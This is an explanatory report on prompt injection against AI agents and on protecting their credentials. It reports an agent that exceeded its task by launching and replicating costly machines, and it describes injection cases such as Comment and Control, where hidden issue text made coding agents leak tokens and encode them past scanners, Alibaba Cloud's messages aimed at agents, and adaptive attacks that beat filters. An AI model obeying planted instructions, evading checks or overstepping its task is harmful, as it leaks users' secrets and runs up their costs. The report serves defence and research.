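Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security. This is correct but doesn't help much, because the credential in the demonstration was exempt from row-level security. Supabase argued more persuasively that the same thing could happen with any database. It had put warnings around query results telling the model not to follow commands in the results, tested these warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and advised developers never to connect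 an agent to production data.

Supabase also introduced a read-only mode, an option to limit the agent to one project, and settings for turning off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have prevented the data leak in this demonstration because the agent could not have written to the ticket. It would not help if the agent had another tool for sending data out, and Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. Supabase's documentation recommends read-only mode, but developers have to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's address.

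As of September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

### Comment and Control: three coding agents on GitHub

A project on GitHub can use GitHub Actions to run tasks automatically, for example when somebody opens a pull request. Many projects now run coding agents this way. The temporary machine that runs the agent often holds a GitHub token and an API key for a model provider.

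In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents. He developed the attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and called it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the channel criminals use to direct computers they have broken into. The attack uses GitHub to carry both the instructions and the stolen secrets, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

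| Agent | Job | Where hostile text entered | Where the secrets appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Checks proposed changes for security flaws | The title of a pull request | A comment presenting them as a security finding, and the task's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Handles issues and routine coding tasks | The title of an issue and comments on it | A public comment on the issue |
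| GitHub Copilot Agent | Writes code for issues assigned to it | A part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display | A file in a pull request |

All three agents could run commands on the machine that held the secrets. The first two started as soon as the attacker posted something. Copilot started only when someone on the project assigned it the issue, but that person would see only the harmless part of the text.

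Copilot had three extra protections, according to a post by Guan reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). GitHub removed sensitive settings from the program that ran the agent's commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them. It scanned the agent's changes for strings that looked like tokens, so the researchers had the agent encode the tokens first. It also limited which websites the agent could contact, but the agent had to be able to reach GitHub, where the attacker could read the file, which contained four credentials.

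The three companies confirmed the findings and responded differently.

- Anthropic rated the problem critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the one command that the researchers had used to find the secrets and added security advice to the documentation. It also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
- Google paid $1,337. It added warnings to the agent's system prompt but left its tools unchanged, Guan told SecurityWeek, which covered the attack in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.
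- GitHub first closed the report, calling the issue known and saying it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with the code of GitHub's own filter, which showed that the company had tried to prevent exactly this. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500. It described the problem as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

None of these responses removed the agent's access to the secrets. Guan says other commands would do the same job as the one Anthropic blocked, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the change. Anthropic's statement about prompt injection would be reasonable for a tool that only reads code from trusted colleagues, but it is harder to accept for a security review tool because the changes that most need review come from strangers.

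When The Next Web published *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies (Microsoft owns GitHub) had issued an advisory or assigned the flaws the usual public identifiers, so projects running older versions had no notice that they should update.

Guan's work was a demonstration, and he reports no victims. Installing one of these agents does not by itself expose a project, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from tasks started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. However, a project can override this default, and some do.

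### How many projects have the same weakness

Two studies from May 2026 looked for the pattern across GitHub. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that works out whether an outsider's text can reach the agent, how it will appear in the prompt and what the agent can do. The software then writes a hostile message and revises it until the attack works. They found 4,174 GitHub workflows, or automated task sequences, that an outsider could hijack this way.

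Google's official tool for running Gemini on GitHub had a prompt injection flaw. The tool's prompt labelled outsiders' text as untrusted, and the agent could run only a short list of commands. The attacker disguised the instructions as a bug report that needed routine diagnostics, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse, and the attack used only permitted commands. Google has fixed the flaw.

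The other study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), analysed 13,392 workflows and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws. The two totals can't be compared directly, because Fendley and colleagues counted workflows rather than individual flaws. Neither total shows how often anyone attacked these projects.

At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee presented flaws in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the companies' own repositories, with the default configuration.

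*GitInject* (2026) tested an issue that posed as a credential audit and asked the agent to post its token. The attack failed on the Claude and Gemini workflows in the study. The paper found that leading models resisted direct requests for secrets better in issues than in pull requests.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to its customers' agents

The best-documented real event from the second half of 2026 involves Alibaba Cloud rather than a criminal. It began in the week of 30 November, when a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an agent to make ordinary queries about servers, databases and billing through the company's official command-line tool. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account.

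After about an hour, requests to several services began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text written for the agent instead of the usual answer. The text claimed that the client had to identify itself and asked for:

- the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address the developer used for code
- the name and model of the agent
- the address of the project's code repository
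- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

Alibaba Cloud didn't need any of this information to answer the queries. The text relied on the agent's access to the developer's own computer, including its settings and configuration files, rather than on the agent's cloud permissions. An agent that followed the instructions would have sent the details to an address given in the text.

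To find out where the text came from, the developer repeated the requests with a different program and checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. His computer had no added certificate that would have let someone alter the traffic on the way. The text came back only when a request carried the exact string that identifies the official tool, and a small change to the string produced an ordinary error.

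One person ran these tests, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. But on 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that frequent requests from the developer's agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use any details it gathered only for security. Frequent requests don't fully explain the result, because a single request with the right identifying string also returned the text. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or connection, but nobody has established this.

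Alibaba Cloud promised to stop returning such messages as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use. It's unclear whether the change is complete.

The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

A company may have good reasons to check for automated abuse, but it could have refused the requests or asked the customer for an explanation. Instead, it addressed the agent, which might have handed over the information without the developer seeing the question. The case also shows a limit of certificates, which can prove that a response came from Alibaba Cloud but not that its contents are safe to follow.

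### Attempts by unknown attackers

Criminals and other unknown parties also plant instructions for agents. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They used two AI models to narrow the results, then reviewed every remaining item by hand.

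They counted something as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it. Alibaba Cloud's message would arguably meet this definition. They found 43 attacks on GitHub, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that a project uses to sort issues, review code or run automated tasks. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first.

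One of these attacks, in July 2026, targeted Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. A maintainer would have seen an ordinary bug report about API keys, but hidden text instructed the agent that looks for duplicate issues to encode the project's GitHub token and copy it to a place where a later step might print it. The encoding would have kept GitHub from masking the token in logs.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models used in place of the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before giving the model the text, none succeeded.

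The count of 43 is low partly because of the method. The search covered only public items and, in issues and comments, only one way of hiding text. It would have missed the visible pull request title that worked on Claude Code Security Review. Searching for suspicious phrases would not have solved this, because when the researchers tried it on a month of data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it.

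Most of the hidden text found was not hostile. About two thirds consisted of notes that projects leave for their own agents, such as which agent has claimed a task. Ten projects used these notes to record approvals or skipped checks. The notes are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment can forge one without writing anything that looks like an attack.

Outside GitHub, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks.

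Some attackers use their own AI agents to break into systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that tried to obtain AWS credentials from Perplexity, but the AI search company blocked it. Related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Nothing so far shows that the attacker's agent misled a victim's agent with injected text in any of these cases.

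### Why a successful attack may stay hidden

Demonstrations are much easier to find than confirmed thefts, because researchers publish their successes and thieves have good reason to hide theirs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

The cases suggest several reasons why a victim might not notice an attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. In ShadowLeak, the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers. The secrets that Claude Code Security Review exposed also appeared in a log that, according to Guan, normal users rarely check. If someone later used one of those API keys, the owner would see the same unauthorised usage as after any other leak, and an investigator might well blame a careless commit.

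Vendors can also fix a vulnerability without telling customers to check for past damage. Microsoft published an advisory about EchoLeak after fixing it, but projects that used the three coding agents received no advisory at the time.

Criminals may also seldom need these attacks. The React2Keys attacker, for example, stole credentials from unpatched servers without having to manipulate a model. The low number of confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence about how often injection would work if more criminals tried it.

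### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

According to Willison, these thefts require an agent that has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The table shows how it applies to the five cases.

| Case | Private data and the permission used | Untrusted content | Way out | Known harm |
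| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Emails and files, through the employee's access | An email from outside | An image address in Copilot's answer | None known (demonstration) |
| GitHub tool server, 2025 | Private repositories, through a credential for the whole account | A public issue | A public pull request | None (demonstration) |
| Supabase tool server, 2025 | The whole database, through an administrator credential | A support ticket | A reply in the same ticket | None known (demonstration) |
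| Comment and Control, 2026 | API keys and tokens, through commands on the machine that held them | Pull request titles, issues and comments | Comments, a log and a pull request | None known (demonstration) |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | Details of the developer's computer and agent, through local access | Error messages from the cloud provider | A request to an address in the message | No known disclosure (real event) |

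All five cases meet the three conditions, but a developer checking for them in advance could easily have missed one. Copilot had no tool for sending messages, and Microsoft had tried to block external links and images, but data could still leave through a feature of the application that displayed the answers. Alibaba Cloud's customers had little reason to treat the provider's own error messages as untrusted content. In the Supabase case, data could leave through the ticket, which looks like a place to store data rather than publish it.

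Other sources define the conditions differently. Supabase lists a model that interprets instructions, tools that it can call by itself, and access to sensitive data. This list leaves out the attacker's text and describes almost any useful agent, so it can't be used to separate risky agents from the rest. Fendley and colleagues require that the attacker's text reaches the prompt, that credentials are present while the agent runs, and that the agent can both access and disclose them. Their last condition is useful for checking whether a restriction really keeps the agent away from a secret, which GitHub's filter on Copilot failed to do.

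All five cases needed all three of Willison's conditions, but they all involve disclosure. Other kinds of harm can require only untrusted content and an agent with the power to do something harmful. An agent that can make payments and reads one of the websites that Zscaler found could lose its owner's money even if it has no access to private data. An agent with write access to a database could delete records because of a malicious support ticket, even if it has no way to send data outside the company.

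Data can also leak without any untrusted content in the prompt, as happened with the postmark-mcp tool server and apparently with the agents that posted API keys on Moltbook. In these cases, access to private data and a way to send it out were enough, because the fault was in the tool or the agent itself.

An attempted theft can still fail when all three conditions are met. The model has to follow the injected text, and the replayed GitHub attacks mostly failed even against the small model. A person who reviews each tool call may also stop the agent in time.

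The refund assistant meets all three conditions every time it answers a complaint. If the shop removed any one of them completely, the assistant could no longer do its job.

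## Protecting and limiting credentials

The refund assistant needs its mailbox and order database, but it may not need API keys stored on a server. A program running in a cloud already has an identity there, and some model providers now accept proof of that identity instead of a key.

### Workload identity federation

With workload identity federation, a program proves where it is running and exchanges the proof for a temporary credential. Suppose the shop's AI gateway runs on AWS and calls Claude models. Anthropic describes the exchange, which would go like this:

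1. The gateway requests an identity token from AWS. This is a short signed statement that identifies the program's cloud role.
2. The gateway sends the token to Anthropic, along with the ID of a rule that the shop's administrator created earlier.
3. Anthropic checks AWS's signature and compares the details in the token with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for a service account, which here means an identity for a program within the shop's Anthropic organisation.
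5. The gateway sends the access token with each model request and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The administrator can set the access token to last from one minute to 24 hours. Anthropic also limits it to twice the remaining life of the identity token, so access ends soon after AWS stops confirming the program's identity.

Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available for the whole Claude API on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI supports federation for its API and, in beta, for its coding agent, Codex. Both companies accept identities from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and GitHub Actions. Amazon Bedrock customers can use a cloud role directly. Bedrock also issues API keys, and AWS recommends short-term keys for production and long-term keys only for exploration.

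Anthropic still accepts API keys, so customers can switch to federation one program at a time, but they can easily leave an old key behind. Anthropic's development kits look for an API key before they try federation. If a key is still in the server's settings, the program keeps using it without warning, and the developers may think they have removed a risk that is still there. Codex, by contrast, uses federation when it finds settings for both.

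A rule may also accept too many programs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a rule accepts automated tasks from a particular GitHub repository only if they run on its main branch. Without the branch condition, a task on any other branch could get the same credential.

Federation doesn't stop an intruder who can run code on the server, because the intruder's code can usually request an identity token just as the legitimate program does. But once the owner removes the intruder, any copied tokens soon expire, whereas a copied API key works until someone revokes it.

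### Tokens bound to their sender

The access tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI issue this way are still bearer credentials, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. A sender-bound token works only with a private key that the program never sends.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The program uses the private key to sign a short proof for each request. The service rejects the request if the proof is missing or doesn't match the fingerprint.

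With mutual TLS, the program presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token can contain a fingerprint of that certificate, which binds the token to it. Google Cloud's *Configure certificate-based access for Workload Identity Federation* describes this kind of binding as a protection against credential theft.

OpenAI offers part of this protection. Its *Mutual TLS* explains that a customer can require a certificate in addition to the usual credential. This also works with ordinary API keys, so a key copied from a public repository would be useless by itself. However, according to *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, the token is not tied to a particular certificate and works with any that the customer's settings accept. A thief could combine a token from one program with a certificate and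 private key from another. OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates, so a customer who loses a private key has to change the settings to block it.

Sender-bound tokens are only as safe as the private key. If the key is stored in a file next to the token, a thief can copy both. Some hardware can use a private key without revealing it to software, but an intruder on the machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests.

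### Separate keys, narrow roles and replacement

If several applications share a key, its owner can't easily tell which one leaked it, and revoking it interrupts them all. Anthropic's *Workspaces* says that each key belongs to a single workspace, so the shop could put the refund assistant and its developers' coding tools in separate workspaces. On the Gemini API, all keys in a project share its spending limits, so a separate key makes a leak easier to trace and stop but doesn't limit its cost.

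Narrow permissions can reduce the losses from a stolen key. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a theft from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its virtual machines and ran up $14,000 in Bedrock charges in a day. The agency had built a chatbot to run on Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected to pay less than $100, but the keys gave full access to Bedrock. The thieves could still have used keys limited to Haiku, but each request would have cost the agency less.

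Broad permissions can also help a thief avoid detection. A chatbot doesn't need permission to delete safety filters or disable logging, but the standard policy behind Bedrock's own API keys grants both, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*.

After a credential leaks, the owner has to disable it and issue a new one. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes two ways to disable a Bedrock key. The owner can block the identity behind the key from making calls with it or, for a short-term key, invalidate the session that produced it.

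Replacing keys on a fixed schedule gives much less protection than having credentials expire automatically after an hour. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random time, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. In hrbrmstr's honeypot study, one thief began testing credentials within ten seconds. METR shortened the life of its credentials after its key was stolen.

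### Keeping credentials out of the model's view

In the broker pattern, the model specifies an action or a connection, and a separate component, the broker, adds the credential to the request. The agent can't reveal the key because it can't read it. To check a parcel, for example, the refund assistant's model would specify the courier connection and the parcel number. The broker would look up the courier's API key, attach it, send the request and return only the result.

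A well-designed broker also attaches each credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to use the courier connection with the attacker's own web address, and the broker would send the key there.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the product's sandbox, once with a connection to GitHub and once with one to FRED, a source of economic data. They decided in advance what each of their 16 probes should find, and all 16 gave the expected result.

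| Control area | Probes | What the researchers expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential tied to its service | 5 | The vault adds the credential only to requests for the right service |
| Program settings | 2 | No credential in the environment variables |
| Files | 2 | No credential in the usual storage locations |
| Other websites | 2 | No credential in requests to unrelated sites |
| Visibility to the code | 2 | The code can't see the credential in its own request |
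| Cloud metadata | 2 | The metadata services are unreachable |
| Normal use | 1 | An authorised request to GitHub succeeds |

The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed many of the other probes. To probe other websites, the researchers sent requests to sites that return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies.

The FRED connection failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. GitHub was therefore the only service for which they confirmed that the vault supplied a working credential.

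In this small test, a company evaluated its own product. The researchers chose the probes themselves and warn that the results can't be used to estimate how often the vault would fail. They didn't test what happens when a legitimate service redirects a request, or when an attacker controls the service that receives the credential. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its keys or separates its customers. The evidence supports the basic design, but it doesn't show that the vault would withstand a determined attacker.

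The researchers also used their own judgement to rate eight threats with and without the vault, on a scale up to 25. With the vault, the rated risk from secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The risk from indirect prompt injection remained at 12, down from 25, because an attacker can still influence which action the model chooses.

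A broker might have stopped METR's agent from revealing its provider key. The intruder could still have used the agent through the open dashboard, but only until METR closed it. Like an AI gateway, a broker holds many credentials in one place, so a break-in there could expose all of them.

### Spending caps and alerts

A spending alert sends a message but lets requests continue, while a hard cap blocks them. The difference is easy to miss on a settings page where users enter a monthly budget.

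| Service | Limit before the customer changes anything | Limit the customer can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | A monthly limit that OpenAI sets for the account's usage tier | A hard monthly cap for the organisation or a project |
| Claude API | The organisation's limit | A lower monthly cap for any workspace except the default one |
| Gemini API | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 and above a month, depending on the tier | A monthly cap for each project |
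| Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | No spending cap | A monthly cap on the service in one project |
| Amazon Bedrock | No spending cap | A block that the customer builds |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that setting a monthly amount doesn't stop traffic unless the customer also turns on enforcement. OpenAI removed hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to Baker's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026). Customers who had relied on the caps complained in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A customer who set a cap in 2025 should therefore check that it still works.

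Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* says that customers can't set a cap on the default workspace, so an organisation that never creates another workspace has only its overall limit. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* says that workspaces have no monthly cap unless a customer adds one.

The default Gemini caps protect new accounts best. Google's *Billing* says that an account automatically moves to the top tier once it has paid $1,000 in total and at least 30 days have passed since its first payment. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports on a small company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month. At that rate, a company would qualify for the top tier in its sixth month, and its default cap would rise to at least $20,000, more than 100 times its usual monthly spending. A project cap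 of $300 would suit it better.

Spending caps don't take effect instantly. Google's billing data for the Gemini API can be about ten minutes late, and long-running tasks may push spending past a project's cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that customers pay for any excess caused by such delays.

The delay is a bigger problem on AWS. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* shows how to connect a budget to a small program that blocks a role once spending reaches the limit. But the budget relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours late, according to InfoQ. In the agency's case, the thieves could have spent the full $14,000 before the block took effect. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a version that reads the model logs instead and works in nearly real time.

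Since 19 August 2026, AWS's service for detecting unusual costs has covered third-party Bedrock models such as Claude without any setup (AWS, 2026). Its alerts may help a customer who never created a budget, but someone still has to read them and disable the credential.

If a thief uses up the monthly spending cap, the owner's application also stops, as it would with an exhausted quota, until someone raises the cap or the month ends. Giving each application its own cap keeps the others running.

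### Call logs and decoy credentials

Call logs can reveal credential theft before the bill does. AWS records a model request within minutes, according to InfoQ, but its cost may not appear until the next day. An owner can set an alert for requests from an unfamiliar address or for a model that the application never uses.

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* says that AWS records ordinary Bedrock model requests by default, including who sent them and from which address, but doesn't record calls to Bedrock's hosted agents unless the customer turns on a separate type of log. For streamed replies, AWS also records the number of tokens, which lets an owner estimate the cost without waiting for the bill.

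Bedrock's optional log of prompts and replies doesn't include requests sent through an alternative address called bedrock-mantle, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Someone using stolen credentials at that address would leave no record of their prompts in the log.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that customers have to enable Data Access logs on Google's Agent Platform. These logs record model calls, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. A customer who enables them after a theft can't recover entries for earlier calls.

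Decoy credentials can reveal a theft with very few false alarms. The owner leaves a fake AWS key where a thief would look, such as next to the real keys in a configuration file. No legitimate program uses the fake key, so any attempt to use it suggests that someone has copied the file. The owner can then replace the real keys.

A decoy credential triggers an alarm only if a thief tries to use it. Thieves who collect credentials in bulk often test everything they find, so a decoy should work well against them. It would probably not have helped METR, whose attacker asked an agent for one particular key.

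### A bound on the loss

Expiry, detection and caps limit the cost of a stolen credential in different ways, and a simple formula combines them. Let *r* be the most a thief can spend in a day, *E* the number of days until the credential expires, *D* the number of days until the owner detects the theft and revokes the credential, and *C* the spending cap. Then:

Loss ≤ min(*r* × min(*E*, *D*), *C*)

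The loss is at most the thief's daily spending times the number of days until the credential expires or someone detects the theft, whichever comes first, and never more than the spending cap. In METR's case, about $600,000 of usage over 21 days averages roughly $28,600 a day. The table assumes that the thief spent at this constant rate.

| Situation | Calculation | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened, with no cap | $28,600 × 21 days | About $600,000 |
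| No cap, detection after one day | $28,600 × 1 day | $28,600 |
| $10,000 cap, no detection | Spending reaches the cap in about 8 hours | $10,000 |
| $100,000 cap, no detection | Spending reaches the cap in 3.5 days | $100,000 |
| $100,000 cap, detection after one day | Detection comes first | $28,600 |
| Token that expires after one hour | $28,600 ÷ 24 | About $1,200 |

Even if METR's key had allowed a spending cap, a $10,000 cap on the whole account might have blocked METR's own evaluations. A separate key with a low cap for the researcher's personal machine would have been more practical. Even without a cap, detection within a day would have reduced the loss by about 95%.

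The one-hour figure assumes that the thief can't get another token. An intruder who still controls the machine can keep renewing the token, so detection or the cap limits the misuse instead.

The loss can exceed the formula's result for two reasons. First, a cap may not take effect immediately. At METR's rate, a ten-minute delay would add about $200, but a full day would add $28,600, nearly three times the $10,000 cap. Second, monthly caps reset, so a three-week theft that runs past the end of a month could use up the cap twice. A daily cap avoids most of this problem. Anthropic gives an example of a company gateway that limits each contractor to $100 a day.

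Other organisations also can't safely use METR's average as their value of *r*. The Mexican company lost about $41,000 a day, and some of Mandiant's clients lost more than $100,000 in a single day. An owner can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the account's usage quota by the price of the most expensive model the credential gives access to, as Sysdig did for its worst-case estimate.

The formula covers only money. If the credential also gives access to customer records, an hour may be long enough to copy all of them.

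### When the program misuses its own credential

An agent can run up charges using valid credentials that nobody has stolen. InfoQ describes a May 2026 incident in which someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent started five large virtual machines and then repeatedly copied the whole setup. The owner noticed a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

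Nobody had stolen the credential or tricked the agent. Temporary tokens would not have helped, because the agent could have renewed them. A role that allowed only small machines would have kept the cost down.

An attacker who misleads an agent can do damage with requests that cost almost nothing. Even if the shop replaced every stored key with federation, bound each token to its machine and kept all credentials in a broker, a customer's email could still lead the refund assistant to send out a stranger's address. The lookup would cost a few cents at most and would not touch any of the decoys.

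## Limiting what a misled agent can do

To keep its refund assistant from sending out a stranger's address, a shop can try to stop the model from following injected text. It can also assume the model will sometimes follow such text, and limit what the resulting tool calls can do.

### Defences that try to recognise an attack

Some developers train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. Others change the prompt by marking or encoding the outside text (spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after it (prompt sandwiching). A third defense is a filter, a separate model that classifies text as safe or hostile, often before the agent reads it.

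Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying bills and booking hotels, while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. The benchmark comes with a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker tries something else when an attack fails.

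Researchers tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. All their methods repeat the same loop of trying a text, scoring the result and revising the text. In some tests, a program revised the text using the model's internal calculations. In others, an attacker model learned from its successes, or a model rewrote the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund.

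Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority of them. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against the specially trained model MetaSecAlign.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
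| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent treats the malicious action as part of that request.

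Together, the human participants succeeded in every scenario they tried. The researchers also ran an automated search on a subset of these scenarios, and it succeeded 69% of the time. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean any one attacker would always succeed.

The tests also favoured the attacker in ways that may not apply to the refund assistant. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power. The automated attack on the filters also had access to their confidence scores, whereas someone who emails the shop sees only the replies.

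*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacking program much less help. The program had six rounds to improve and learned only whether each attempt had worked. Against an agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against the PIGuard filter still rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6%, so a filter's score depends heavily on the model behind it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the fixed attacks without any defence, so almost any defence tested on it would look good.

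Filters also interfere with legitimate work. PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. At the refund shop, a filter that looks for instructions could easily block a customer's message that says "please send the replacement to my office".

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide more of what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the text determined the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. For two kinds of more precise request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. The shop's request to handle the next complaint is closer to the to-do list, since the complaint largely determines what the assistant should do.

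Filters are easy to add, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. But none of the twelve defences limits what an agent can do once an attack gets past it.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the email arrives

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A privileged model has the tools and refers to the text by a label, without ever reading it.

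CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains its design with an example about a meeting reminder. At the refund shop it would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the shop's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program for the task.
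2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email, such as the order number, the quarantined model reads the email and returns the value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from the email keeps the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the shop's rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

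The program might look like this:

```python
email = get_next_email()
order_id = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order = lookup_order(order_id)
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the complaint", email, order)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

Suppose again that the customer with order 48213 adds a note, this time to ask for order 48212. The note can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the assistant search the mailbox or write to someone else. But it might make the quarantined model return the wrong order number. The program would then run as planned and send the customer a stranger's address.

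Debenedetti and colleagues found that the fixed plan in Willison's original design protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass between steps).

CaMeL's labels cover the data flow. They record the sources of each value and its permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL. If the label on order 48212 lists only the shop and the customer who placed it as permitted readers, the interpreter refuses to send a reply containing that record to anyone else, without having to recognise the note as an attack.

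However, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the shop forgot to specify who may read an order, the interpreter would let the reply through. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he says that anything requiring users to think about security policies makes him nervous.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach, CaMeL, "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In tests by other researchers for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper introduces, completed 59.

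The 30% may understate what CaMeL can do, because the researchers had to adapt its code to their test. The setup matters a great deal. CaMeL's planning model writes code for data it has not seen, so it needs to know in advance what each tool returns, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't say. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, with the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five models. (One of the other nine was their own.)

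Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks after adding the missing tool descriptions. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

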